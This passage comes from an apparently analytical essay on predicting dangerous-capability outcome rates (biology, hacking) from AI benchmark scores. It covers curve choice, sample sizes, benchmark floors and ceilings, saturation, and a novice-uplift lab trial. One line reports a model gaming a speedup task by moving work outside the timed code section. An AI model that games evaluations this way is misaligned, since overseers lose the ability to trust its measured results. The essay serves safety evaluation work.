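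The advice fails in the example because the studies' rates are in the tail, while the rate being predicted is near the middle. To pass through 5% and 15%, the logistic slope has to be 1.99 times the probit slope, but the two curves match near 50% when the multiplier is about 1.6. *Interchangeability between factor analysis, logistic IRT, and normal ogive IRT*, a paper on the statistics of exam questions, notes that no single multiplier matches the two curves everywhere, because larger ones work better in the tails and smaller ones elsewhere. Curves matched in the tail therefore disagree in the middle, and in this example the logistic predicts 52% and the probit 45%.

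Zorn then argues for the logistic curve, partly because its slope estimates remain valid when researchers deliberately collect more successes than random sampling would produce, which is useful when successes are rare. But this property helps only with estimating the slope of a logistic curve, and is not evidence that the relation stays logistic up to a score of 0.80.

### The reverse case

The same problem arises when the anchor studies cover strong models and the model being assessed is weak. In another invented example, the outcome rate is 40% at a score of 0.60 and 60% at 0.80, and the developer wants to release a small model that scores 0.25.

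The linear curve falls by one percentage point for every 0.01 of score, so it gives a rate of 5% at the small model's score, which is 0.35 below the weaker study's. The logistic curve has a slope of 4.05, which lowers the log-odds from −0.405 to −1.82 and the rate to 14%. The probit curve gives 13% and the Cauchy curve 19%. Of these four curves, only the linear one puts the small model below a decision threshold of 10%, and only the Cauchy puts it above a threshold of 15%. Two lopsided curves, the log-log and the complementary log-log, give 8% and 17%. Toxicologists face the same problem when they infer the effect of a low dose from animals that received high ones.

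Here the logistic and probit curves nearly coincide, because the studies lie on either side of 50%, where both curves are almost straight. The ratio of their slopes is 1.60, in line with textbook values, and even at 0.25 they are only about one point apart. The larger disagreement is between the Cauchy curve and the other three (the logistic, the probit and the line).

An extra study between the first two would be even less useful than in the upward case. At 0.70, halfway between them, the linear, probit, logistic and Cauchy curves all give exactly 50% by symmetry, so no amount of data at that score could distinguish them. A study at 0.65 would barely help, since the line gives 45.00% and the logistic curve 44.95%. All four curves have zero curvature at 50%, so the squared term in their Taylor expansions around that point vanishes, and they separate only through the cubic and later terms.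 They therefore stay close over a wider range of scores, and a modeller who sees them agree so closely may trust them too far.

In both examples, the linear fit gives a lower rate than the logistic fit. If the true relation resembles a logistic curve, a developer who chooses a line for its simplicity is therefore more likely to clear the model, whether they extrapolate up or down.

### How many attempts would tell the curves apart

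Since the curves in the first example do differ slightly at 0.40, a large enough study there could in principle choose between them. If one curve predicts a rate of p₀ and another p₁, the number of independent attempts needed is about

n = [1.96·√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84·√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of wrongly rejecting the first curve to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of rejecting it if the second is right. With the logistic curve's 8.8% as p₀ and the line's 10.0% as p₁, n is about 4,500. The next table gives the number of attempts needed to tell the logistic curve from each of the others, at 0.40 and 0.80.

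| Alternative to the logistic curve | Attempts needed at 0.40 | Attempts needed at 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 4,500 | 40 |
| Sigmoid with a 30% ceiling | 28,000 | 30 |
| Probit | 140,000 | 400 |
| Exponential | 370,000 | 30 |
| Complementary log-log | 1.5 million | 300 |

These are underestimates because they treat the rates at 0.30 and 0.50 as known exactly. If the developer had to estimate all three rates from studies of equal size, it would need about 7,000 attempts at each score, or 21,000 in total, to show that the relation bends at all. By comparison, the 2025 laboratory trial of AI help for biology novices had 153 participants.

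Differences between the studies could also shift the outcome rates. Different volunteers, a stricter marking rule or an easier version of the task could each shift a rate by more than 1.2 points, so a bend of that size between three studies might reflect how the researchers ran them. Larger samples within each study would give a more precise estimate of these shifts but wouldn't remove them.

A study at 0.80 needs far fewer attempts because the curves are so far apart there. But it would have to use the new model, or another with a similar score, so it would directly measure the rate the curve was meant to predict. The developer would no longer need the curve for that model, though the result would help with later models.

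Statisticians have known for decades that such curves are hard to tell apart. Chambers and Cox (1967), in *Discrimination Between Alternative Binary Response Models*, studied experiments with three dose levels, similar to an evaluator's three anchor studies. They calculated how often a significance test would reject the logistic curve when the probit was true, and how often it would reject the probit when the logistic was true. They needed both tests because neither curve is a special case of the other, so failing to reject one isn't evidence against the other. They used these results to find the best spacing of doses, but still concluded that "even modest sensitivity" required about 1,000 observations. An evaluator also can't choose benchmark scores the way a toxicologist chooses doses, because the scores depend on which models companies have built.

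Measures of fit may not identify the right curve. *Choosing Between the Logit and Probit Models* (Giles, 2016) summarises a 2010 study by Chen and Tsurumi of five such measures, including the Akaike criterion. None of the five was good at picking the right curve when successes and failures were about equally common. When one outcome was much more common, only two worked, and those needed at least 1,000 observations. The evenly balanced data were probably uninformative because such data tend to come from the middle of the curve, where the logistic and probit hardly differ.

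Curves with very different tails are somewhat easier to distinguish. Koenker and Yoon simulated data from the Student t family, which runs from the Cauchy curve, with one "degree of freedom", towards the probit as the degrees of freedom increase. A test distinguished one degree of freedom from two about half the time with 500 observations and about 80% of the time with 1,000. Their simulated observations had hundreds of different values of the explanatory variable, and many were far out in the tails. Anchor studies at two or three scores cover far less of the curve.

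The same simulations show how much error the wrong curve causes within the observed range. When the true curve was Cauchy, the predicted probabilities from a probit fitted to 500 observations were off by 6.5 percentage points on average and by 18.6 points at the worst point. An average error that looks tolerable can therefore hide an error nearly three times as large at a particular score.

With plenty of data at many levels, the misfit does become visible, though not always in the overall measure of fit. Donoho and Tanner (2009), in *Observed Universality of Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Geometry*, measured how often a computer program could recover a signal exactly from too few measurements. They ran 1,000 trials at each level of difficulty and fitted logistic, probit and Cauchy curves to the success rates. The probit had the highest likelihood of the three but the worst fit where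 success was rarest. It missed badly at the most extreme point because it approached zero too fast. The logistic curve was nearly as good overall, and its errors were more evenly spread. The probit seemed adequate when Donoho and Tanner looked only at the plain differences between observed and predicted rates. They found the problem by using rescaled errors, which are more sensitive at the extremes.

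### What a confidence interval leaves out

A developer might hope that an honest confidence interval would cover all this. To see why it doesn't, suppose that each study in the first example had 400 attempts, with 20 successes at a score of 0.30 and 60 at 0.50. Extending any of the two-parameter curves to 0.80 means computing

z(0.80) = 2.5·z(0.50) − 1.5·z(0.30)

so the sampling error in one study is multiplied by 2.5 and the error in the other by 1.5. For the logistic curve, the resulting 95% interval runs from 29% to 74%. For the linear curve, it runs from 21% to 39%. A developer who chose the line could report, with no mistake in the arithmetic, an interval that lies entirely below the 40% threshold.

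If each study had 10,000 attempts and found the same rates, the logistic interval would shrink to 47–57% and the linear one to 28–32%. At most one of these intervals can contain the true rate, even though both curves fit the studies perfectly. More attempts at the same two scores narrow each interval but don't bring the two predictions closer together.

The interval estimates how much the prediction would vary if someone repeated the studies many times and refitted the same type of curve each time. The number of successes would change by chance, but the link function would stay the same, so the interval leaves out uncertainty about the choice of link function, however large that uncertainty is.

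If the modeller gives each curve a weight, the total variance of the prediction is the average variance within the curves plus the variance between their predictions. The usual interval omits the second part. With equal weights on the six curves in the first table, the standard deviation between their predictions at 0.80 is about 17 percentage points. The logistic curve's own standard error, with 10,000 attempts per study, is about 2.5 points, so the omitted part can account for nearly all the uncertainty. Equal weights are arbitrary, but the studies give no basis for choosing better ones because all six curves fit them equally well.

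In *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, Gary King and Langche Zeng (2006) call the general problem model dependence. They define it as the distance between the predictions of two plausible models that fit about equally well near the centre of the data. In their example, a linear and a quadratic model are indistinguishable within the data, but further out the quadratic model's predictions fall outside the linear model's confidence interval.

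They also prove that the possible disagreement grows with distance, and the proof needs only two assumptions. One is that the two models, g₁ and g₂, give nearly the same prediction at a central point x*. The other is that neither is infinitely steep, so each changes by at most some constant, L₁ or L₂, per unit of distance. To get from one model's prediction at x to the other's, one can go back along the first curve to x*, step across to the second curve, and go out along it to x. The direct gap can't exceed the sum of the three steps:

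|g₁(x) − g₂(x)| ≤ (L₁ + L₂)·|x − x*| + |g₁(x*) − g₂(x*)|

The last term is close to zero by assumption, so the limit on disagreement is roughly proportional to the distance from the data. The result holds for any pair of models that meet the assumptions, including ones nobody has thought of.

The bound is loose. In the example, the logistic curve's slope never exceeds 1.51 and the line's slope is 0.5, so the bound allows them to differ by up to 82 percentage points when extrapolating from 0.40 to 0.80. They actually differ by 22. The bound is only an upper limit, so two particular models may stay close together well beyond the data. It grows in proportion to the distance from the data, not the square of that distance, because King and Zeng assume that the models agree in level but not that they agree in slope. The Taylor argument assumes more and is more accurate close to the studies.

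Their most useful point for an inability argument is that choosing a model more carefully can't solve the problem. A modeller writes down a functional form as if it held for every value of x, but can check it only in or near the data. If several models fit there, comparing their fit further can't show which is best elsewhere. The remedies they list are better data, better theory or a different question.

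King and Zeng also propose measuring how far a point lies from the data before fitting a curve. Their measure divides the distance between two points by the range of the data (with several variables, it averages these ratios). The range in the example is 0.20, so a score of 0.80 is 1.5 ranges from the stronger study and 2.5 from the weaker one. A score of 0.52 is only 0.1 and 1.1 ranges away. A developer can report these distances without defending any particular curve, though they don't estimate the error.

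Not everyone accepts that such measures should ignore what the modeller believes about the curve. Sambanis and Michaelides proposed alternatives in 2008 that rely on further assumptions. King and Zeng replied in *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals* (2009), conceding that their own measures may be too conservative if those assumptions are right. But they object that observational data can't test the assumptions and that researchers are usually unsure of the functional form. By that standard, a developer who wants to rely on a logistic prediction at 0.80 needs a reason for the logistic shape from outside the two studies, such as evidence about how difficulty varies between real attempts.

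## Floors and ceilings in the proxy score

A benchmark score is a nonlinear measure of ability. It increases with ability when the test's difficulty roughly matches the model's level, and it barely changes when the model is far weaker or far stronger. A logistic curve that predicts harmful success from the raw score does not account for this flattening.

### Why scores flatten at both ends

On multiple-choice tests, the floor is the score a model would get by guessing, which is about 25% when each question has four options. The floor is much lower if the model has to pick every correct statement from a list, because deciding at random whether to tick each of five statements gets the whole set right about once in 32 tries. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of 322 questions from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio on practical laboratory problems, uses this second format. Human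 experts averaged 22.1% on it, less than guessing would score on a four-option test.

Real floors are less exact than this. A model that can rule out two of four options will average 50% by guessing between the other two. A capable model can also score below the guessing floor if it refuses to answer and the marker counts refusals as errors. SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of the questions in one of its tests on human pathogens.

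Hacking exercises leave little room for guessing, so their floor is close to zero. A model scores at the floor when every task is too hard for it, and the research organisation Epoch AI points out that a bad model and an extremely bad one then get the same score. Similarly, models of different ability all score at the ceiling when every task is too easy for them.

Faulty questions lower the ceiling. If 3% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 97%. *KAIO* (2025), which introduces a set of hard Korean questions, suggests that the difference between a score of 85% and one of 90% often reflects such faults more than ability.

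A ceiling is hard to measure precisely. *TamilEOT* (2026) describes a test of whether software can tell when a caller speaking Tamil has finished talking, and estimates that 97.1% of the test's labels are right. That figure combines the accuracy on clips where two sources of labels agreed (99.3%) and the accuracy on the rest (93.5%). It comes from 197 clips judged by one listener, who got three of them wrong. Even with a perfect listener, a sample of that size would leave an uncertainty of about two percentage points either way. A model that scored well above the true ceiling would have to be reproducing errors in the labels.

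### The log-odds of a rescaled score

Suppose that one underlying capability, C, determines both the benchmark score and the outcome rate, and that each follows a logistic curve in C. The score's curve has a floor and a ceiling:

s = floor + (ceiling − floor)/(1 + e^(−k(C − D)))

D is the benchmark's difficulty, the capability at which the score is halfway between floor and ceiling, and k is the steepness. Dividing the score's distance above the floor by its distance below the ceiling leaves only the exponential:

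(s − floor)/(ceiling − s) = e^(k(C − D))

The logarithm of the left-hand side is the log-odds of the score after rescaling it to run from 0 at the floor to 1 at the ceiling. It is a straight line in capability. The outcome rate has its own difficulty, E, and steepness, m, so its log-odds are m(C − E). Solving the first line for C and substituting gives:

log(p/(1 − p)) = m(D − E) + (m/k)·log[(s − floor)/(ceiling − s)]

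The log-odds of the outcome are therefore linear in the rescaled log-odds of the score, not in the raw score. With a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 1, this relationship is the power law between two sets of odds described earlier.

A four-option test might have a floor of 25% and a ceiling of 97%, with capability measured in units that make k equal to 1.

| Score | (s − floor)/(ceiling − s) | Capability relative to the test's difficulty |
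|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9.3 | 2.23 |
| 94% | 23 | 3.14 |
| 96% | 71 | 4.26 |

The rise from 94% to 96% corresponds to a larger gain in capability (1.1 units) than the rise from 90% to 94% (0.9 units). In the middle of the scale, a four-point rise from 59% to 63% takes only 0.2 units. Across the middle half of the range, from 43% to 79%, the rescaled log-odds are nearly linear in the raw score, so using the raw score does little harm.

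The derivation assumes that the score and the outcome rate are both logistic on the same scale of capability, which is a stronger assumption than it may seem. A modeller can always choose a scale on which the score is exactly logistic, but the outcome rate may not be logistic on that scale.

### A threshold score near the top

Suppose the two models with anchor studies had the same outcome rates as in the earlier example, 5% and 15%, but scored 70% and 90% on this test. A logistic curve in the raw score would then predict an outcome rate of only 24% for a perfect score. That is below the 40% decision threshold, so the curve would clear every model, however capable. The rescaled curve reaches 40% at a score of 95.8%.

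For several assumed ceilings, the next table gives the threshold score and the predicted outcome rate for a new model that scores 96%. The floor stays at 25%.

| Assumption | Threshold score | Predicted outcome rate at 96% |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score, no rescaling | never | 20% |
| Ceiling of 100% | 97.8% | 29% |
| Ceiling of 99% | 97.2% | 31% |
| Ceiling of 98% | 96.5% | 35% |
| Ceiling of 97% | 95.8% | 43% |
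| Ceiling of 95% | 94.4% | none, since 96% is above the ceiling |

The new model fails if the ceiling is 97% and passes if it is 98%. If the true ceiling is 97% and the developer assumes 99% or 100%, the threshold score is higher than a model giving only true answers can reach, and no model will fail the test, however dangerous it becomes. Assuming too low a ceiling may instead stop models that could have gone ahead. A developer who is unsure should therefore use the lowest plausible ceiling.

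Chance errors in the score also matter more near the ceiling. On a test with 300 questions, a score of 96% has a margin of error of about 2.2 points. That would hardly matter in the middle of the scale, but here the interval runs from 93.8% to beyond the ceiling, so the matching outcome rate could be anything above 24%.

### How the Rosetta Stone paper handles the curve

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, fits logistic curves to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The fit gives each model a single capability number and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. Because the sets of benchmarks used to test different models overlap, the fit can place two models on one scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmark.

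They started from the simplest assumption they could think of, that scores rise in a straight line with capability between a floor of 0% and a ceiling of 100%. They chose a sigmoid because they expected the corners where the line meets those limits to be smooth in practice. They add that scores do follow roughly sigmoidal paths over time and as training compute grows.

Their curve runs from exactly 0 to exactly 1. A footnote mentions the 25% guessing floor and the ceiling that faulty questions create, but the main fit leaves both out. Leaving them out makes little difference when comparing models in the middle of a benchmark, but near the ends it can reverse which of two improvements looks larger. In the example above, ordinary log-odds turn the two rises into 0.55 and 0.43 units, so the second looks smaller. A model that is only guessing on a four-option test appears to be just 1.1 units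 below the test's difficulty, when it could be any distance below.

Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. Few models do well on these, so most of the data lie on the flat lower part of the curve, where it is hard to tell from the scores how far away the steep part is. Suppose models with capabilities of 1.5 and 2.0 score 1% and 2% on a new benchmark. The logistic curve through those two points reaches 50% at a capability of 4.8. If the second model had scored 4%, the curve would reach 50% at 3.1. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models gain about 0.55 units a year, so two extra correct answers in a hundred would make the predicted date for reaching 50% three years earlier. For a test of dangerous abilities, overestimating difficulty is the unsafe error, because it makes a capable model seem further off than it is.

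In an appendix, they replace the sigmoid with a clipped line, the only other shape they try. The clipped line has a slightly lower average squared error (0.0095 against 0.0098), but the Akaike criterion favours the sigmoid by 18 points, normally a clear margin. They conclude that the two do about equally well in cross-validation, which tests each shape on data left out of the fit. But the two shapes give different results for the example above, because on a clipped line a rise from 90% to 94% is always twice the improvement of a rise from 94% to 96%. More than a thousand scores were enough to rank models sensibly, but not to determine how much improvement one point represents near the ends of the scale.

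### What a floor hides and what a ceiling hides

An inability claim relies on low scores, so it can be wrong without anyone noticing when scores are near the floor. If the benchmark is easier than the real task, a score at the floor is reassuring, since the model fails even at the easy version. If the benchmark is harder, the model may become dangerous before its score moves. In the earlier example of the four-option test, if score and outcome have the same steepness and the harmful task is three units easier than the test, a rise in score from 26% to 28%, which most evaluators would dismiss as noise, corresponds to a rise in the outcome rate from 22% to 47%.

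A ceiling hides differences among strong models. A new model at the ceiling may be much more capable than an already cleared model with the same score, so scoring no higher than the cleared model is weak evidence that the new one is safe. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) calls a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score observed in practice. If they are indistinguishable but score well below that level, the paper calls this stagnation.

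Cybench, the set of capture-the-flag tasks on which SaferAI built its curves, is now saturated. *Section 3*, an online summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 89% of a 35-task subset, Sonnet 4.6 solved 96%, and Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both solved all of it. SaferAI's Cybench curves therefore give the same estimate for Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview, and any stronger model.

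A nearly saturated benchmark can hide a large difference between models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that some people thought Mythos Preview was no better at hacking than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, partly because they compared the two on nearly saturated benchmarks, and partly because some of them were looking at results from an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview. Once newer, harder tests were available, Epoch AI put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability and GPT-5.5 only two or three months ahead.

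In biology, Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that most public multiple-choice benchmarks had saturated rapidly, with VCT an exception. Developers' own tests are nearly as saturated. On two long virology tasks, where Anthropic treats a score above 0.80 as notable, Mythos Preview scored 0.81 and 0.94 in April 2026, and the later Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 in September.

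VCT scores have since bunched together as well. In its September card, Anthropic gives 0.55 for Claude Opus 5, 0.59 for Mythos 5 and 0.58 for Mythos 5.1. An older version of the testing software had put Opus 5 ahead of Mythos 5, by 0.59 to 0.56, and Anthropic does not regard the differences as meaningful. Whether the models are near the top of the test or have stopped improving depends on VCT's ceiling. With a floor of 0.03, a rise from 0.58 to 0.59 corresponds to 0.05 units of capability if the ceiling is 0.95, and 0.7 units if it is 0.60.

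Ranking models against people can't distinguish between models that outscore everyone. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a version of GPT-5.5 that scored 52.0% on VCT, higher than every expert who had taken the test. That put it in the 100th percentile, and any model with a higher score will be in the same percentile.

A saturated test can no longer show that a model lacks a dangerous capability, but it doesn't show that the model is dangerous. Anthropic once used a set of AI research tasks to rule out the ability to speed up AI development dramatically. In April it acknowledged that Mythos Preview exceeded the top human thresholds on all of them, so the tasks could no longer rule this ability out. Anthropic still concluded that the model lacked it, mainly because staff who used the model every day found it nowhere near able to replace senior researchers. Anthropic considers this an informed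 judgement but admits that its basis is hard to convey to outsiders.

### Rescaling, harder tasks and partial credit

Rescaling is the easiest remedy, and Epoch AI used it in its comparison of hacking ability. On CyberGym, where a model must crash real programs by exploiting a flaw described to it, about 5% of the descriptions were too vague, so Epoch AI set the ceiling at 95%. On ExploitGym, where a model must use a flaw to run its own code, the benchmark's creators estimated that only 60–70% of the flaws allow this, so Epoch AI set the ceiling at 65%. It reports that any ceiling of 50% or more would have given similar results on ExploitGym, but suspects that 95% is still too high for CyberGym.

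*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) argues that the best way to find a benchmark's floor and ceiling would be to study it by hand, using trivially simple programs for the floor and a gold standard for the ceiling. This would have taken too much work for the many benchmarks the paper covered, so it estimated ranges from reported results instead. That shortcut is risky for a threshold score, because the highest result so far may reflect the limits of current models and not of the test. Rescaling also can't recover information missing from the score, so two models that both solve every task remain tied under any formula.

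Harder tasks add information but introduce a new floor. In CyScenarioBench, models have to complete whole simulated attacks. Mythos 5 finished 36.7% of runs, Mythos Preview 29.2% and Opus 4.8 16.6%, but Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark both scored 0%. If the models with anchor studies all score zero on the new test, no one can fit a curve to it, because several different outcome rates share one score. New tests also tend to be small. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an exploratory OpenAI test in which a model predicts the results of only 21 unpublished biology experiments.

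A developer can also look within an old benchmark for questions that still distinguish between models. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) used item response theory, which models each question separately. They found that many tasks were no longer informative and that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks thought to matter for real-world risk. An average over all questions dilutes those gains because it includes easy questions that every model gets right.

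Scores with no upper limit avoid the ceiling but have other problems. Anthropic now reports only the open-ended tasks from its AI research set, such as making a piece of code run faster, scored by the speedup. On one task, Opus 4.6's score depended heavily on the setup, with a 190-fold speedup using the standard supporting software and a 427-fold speedup using an experimental version. On another, Mythos Preview moved the work outside the timed section of code, and Anthropic excluded such runs.

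Partial credit addresses the floor by separating models that would otherwise all score near zero. For example, a simulated attack might have ten steps, with any failed step ending the attempt. If a model's chance of passing each step rises from 50% to 70% and then to 80%, its rate of complete success goes from 0.1% to 2.8% to 11%, while the average share of steps it completes goes from 10% to 23% to 36%. The improvement shows up much earlier in the second measure. ExploitBench similarly gives a model credit for each of 16 capabilities it gains over a browser component, up to running arbitrary code.

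Partial credit can mislead because the steps may not be equally hard. A model could complete nine steps out of ten and never succeed if the last one is much harder than the rest. Partial credit can also reward the wrong thing. Anthropic's September card reports a DNA design test with five criteria. Every model got the maximum score on two of them, and the models differed on the other three. Anthropic is not confident that these differences reflect real-world success, since the automatic marking may reject some valid approaches and accept some designs that wouldn't work, and it intends to drop the test.

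## Floors and ceilings in the outcome rate

Outcome rates also have a floor above zero, because some people succeed at a harm-relevant task without any AI, and a ceiling below 100%, because some fail however good the AI is. The largest published anchor study in biology found rates close to the floor, so it helps estimate the level of the curve but provides very little information about its slope.

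### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran this trial from June to August 2025 and reported it in February 2026 in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, worked alone on five tasks over 39 four-hour sessions. Three "core" tasks used low-risk materials to simulate the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial randomly assigned 77 people to have the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who judged the results did not know which group had produced them.

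Four people with AI completed all three core tasks, as did five people without it.

| Task | Success with AI | Success with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| RNA measurement (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, although the one for cell culture came close (p = 0.059). After seeing the results, the researchers fitted a model that pooled all five tasks. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

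Almost everyone had expected higher rates. The researchers had planned the trial around completion rates of 40% with AI and 19% without. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a survey of 77 forecasters and subject experts conducted before the trial. The median predictions were 27% with AI and 12% without. The virologists' predictions were the least accurate, at 40% and 30%.

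### What a rate near the floor says about slope

The trial is most informative about the level of the outcome rate. The AI group had 4 successes in 77, which gives a 95% interval of about 2% to 13%. If the decision threshold were 20%, this interval would support an inability claim for novices using mid-2025 models under these conditions, without a curve, but it would not support that claim at a threshold of 10%.

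The slope is poorly constrained. Based on the counts, AI multiplied the odds of completing the core tasks by about 0.78, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 3.0. Suppose a later model represents as large a gain over the 2025 models as those did over no AI. Starting from 5.2%, a logistic curve predicts a rate of 1% at the low end of that interval and 14% at the high end. After two such gains, it predicts 0.2% or 33%.

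More participants would help, but more are needed when the success rate is near the floor. In cell culture, AI multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8, raising the success rate from 55% to 69%. The same multiplier would raise a rate of 6.6% to only 11%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, a trial needs about 200 people per group when the starting rate is 55% and about 600 when it is 6.6%. The researchers calculated that, at the completion rate they observed without AI, their trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. A co-author of the trial, writing for the evaluation organisation METR, puts its cost at $1.9 million, so a trial several times larger would be expensive.

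It is also unclear which proxy score to give the AI group. Participants could switch between models, and GPT-5 became available partway through, so the group's outcome rate reflects a changing set of models with different scores.

### The same generation of models on computer-based tasks

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology questions and exercises that needed only a computer. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest ones. With AI, accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, a factor of about three and a half. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 is a ratio of odds, not of accuracies. On VCT, the virology test described earlier, the average score rose from 5% to 28%.

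Both studies used models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so their results belong at roughly the same place on the score axis. Their rates without AI were also similar, at about 5% and 6.6%. But a curve fitted to the computer-based results rises to 17%, while a curve fitted to the laboratory results stays flat.

The main reason is that the two studies measured different outcomes. In the computer-based study, success usually meant answering a benchmark question correctly, and an AI model can supply the whole answer. In the laboratory study, participants who had a correct answer still had to carry out the work by hand and succeed at three separate tasks. VCT is itself a common proxy score, so a modeller who used the computer-based study as an anchor would largely be predicting one benchmark score from another.

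Even computer-based tasks don't all follow the same curve. On a long virology exercise, novices with AI scored 53% and those without it scored 58%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that AI made little difference because every participant had received the key scientific paper.

### Successes without AI

A curve for the outcome rate should start at the trial's 6.6% completion rate without AI rather than at zero, which means using the general sigmoid with that baseline as its floor. A decision threshold of 5% would be below the baseline, so the inability claim would fail for every model, even one that gave no help. A regulator would then need a higher threshold, or one that applies to the increase over the baseline.

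Leaving out the baseline can make a strong model look much safer. Suppose two anchor studies find outcome rates of 7% at a score of 0.30 and 10% at 0.50, and a new model scores 0.80. With a logistic F, its predicted outcome rate depends heavily on the assumed baseline.

| Assumed baseline | Predicted outcome rate at 0.80 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 17% |
| 5% | 23% |
| 6% | 32% |
| 6.5% | 47% |

With a baseline of zero, the success rate rises by less than half between the two studies. With a baseline of 6%, the part of the rate due to AI quadruples, from one percentage point to four, and the curve extrapolates this faster growth. Raising the baseline by another half a point adds 15 points to the prediction. The trial had 76 people without AI, which gives a 95% interval for the baseline of roughly 3% to 14%, far too wide for a prediction this sensitive to it. An anchor study with low rates therefore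 needs a large control group as well as a large AI group.

Treating the baseline as a floor also assumes that AI never makes people worse at the task. A model that gives confident but wrong advice could make them worse, and the trial's results don't rule this out.

### Anchor studies with no successes

If nobody succeeds in any anchor study, the slope can't be estimated at all. With n people in each of two studies, the probability of seeing no successes is

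(1 − p₁)ⁿ·(1 − p₂)ⁿ

If two studies both record zero successes, the probability of that result under the fitted curve gets closer to 1 as both predicted rates approach zero. A modeller can choose any slope b and then improve the fit by lowering the intercept a, so there is no best slope. The studies do provide an upper limit on the rate at each score. For zero successes among 77 people, the 95% upper limit is 3.8%. A common shortcut for approximating this limit is to divide 3 by the number of people.

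Suppose the studies at scores of 0.30 and 0.50 each had 77 people and no successes. A logistic curve with rates of 0.1% and 0.2% at those scores would produce that result 79% of the time, and it predicts a rate of 0.6% for a model that scores 0.80. A curve with rates of 0.001% and 2% would produce the same result 21% of the time, too often for the data to rule it out, and it predicts 99.9%. Statistical software may still report a slope if the modeller supplies a prior (an initial assumption about which slopes are plausible), but that slope comes from the prior.

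One study with successes only partly solves the problem, because the study without successes limits how shallow the curve can be but not how steep. If nobody succeeds at a benchmark score of 0.30 and 10% succeed at 0.50, the best-fitting logistic curve is a vertical jump at 0.50, which predicts a 100% success rate at any higher score. But the true rate at 0.30 could be as high as 3.8%, and a curve through 3.8% and 10% predicts 34% at 0.80. If the 10% is exact, the prediction at 0.80 could be anywhere from 34% to 100%.

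### Success that needs several steps

Many harmful tasks, like the ten-step simulated attack described earlier, succeed only if every step does. As the chance of success at each step rises, the overall success rate stays near zero at first and then climbs fast. With five independent steps, a 50% chance at each gives an overall rate of 3%, an 80% chance gives 33%, and a 95% chance gives 77%.

This produces a different curve from the logistic, even if each step follows a logistic curve. Let q be the chance of passing a step, b the slope of its log-odds, and n the number of steps. The overall rate is p = qⁿ, so log p = n·log q, which rises with the score at a rate of n·b·(1 − q). Dividing by 1 − p converts this to the slope of the overall log-odds:

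slope = n·b·(1 − q)/(1 − qⁿ)

On the log-odds scale, the slope is close to n·b when q is small and falls to b as q approaches 1. The curve for a five-step task therefore starts out five times as steep as the curve for a single step and ends up equally steep. A plain logistic curve has the same slope throughout.

Suppose success requires completing five independent steps, and the anchor studies cover two models that have a 30% and a 50% chance of completing each step. Their overall success rates are then 0.24% and 3.1%. A new model has an 80% chance at each step, so its true outcome rate is 33%. If each step's log-odds are linear in the benchmark score, a straight line through the two anchor studies predicts 8% for the new model, and a logistic curve predicts 69%. The line is too low because the outcome rate rises faster at higher scores, and the logistic curve is too high because it assumes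 the log-odds of overall success keep rising as steeply as they did between the anchors. A modeller who knows the number of steps could do better than either, provided the steps are alike and independent.

In the trial, successes on the three core tasks weren't independent. Active Site describes the chance of completing all three as the product of the chances for each. Multiplying the three rates gives 2.0% with AI and 1.2% without, well below the 5.2% and 6.6% that the trial found. Part of the gap arises because participants had to succeed at cell culture before attempting virus production, but allowing for that raises the predictions only to 2.8% and 2.2%. The same people tended to succeed at several tasks, presumably because they were more skilled or more persistent.

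Such clustering makes the climb less abrupt. If better AI doubled the success rates in both cloning and virus production, the chance of completing both would quadruple if the tasks were independent, but only double if the same people always succeeded at both. Parry and colleagues also asked their forecasters to predict the results of a repeat trial. After learning the 2025 results, the median forecaster expected 7% of the AI group to complete the core tasks in 2026 and 11% in 2030. This very gradual curve may be right, but nine completions across two groups are too few to distinguish it from the early part of a steep one.

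### Why an outcome rate may stop short of 100%

Some ceilings come from the study itself. In the trial, 25 of the 153 participants dropped out or missed too many sessions. Only four of those 25 succeeded at cell culture, compared with 91 of the other 128. Better AI could have done little for people who were absent, so the success rate for the whole group could hardly have risen above about 85%. A determined attacker might not give up, in which case this ceiling would not apply.

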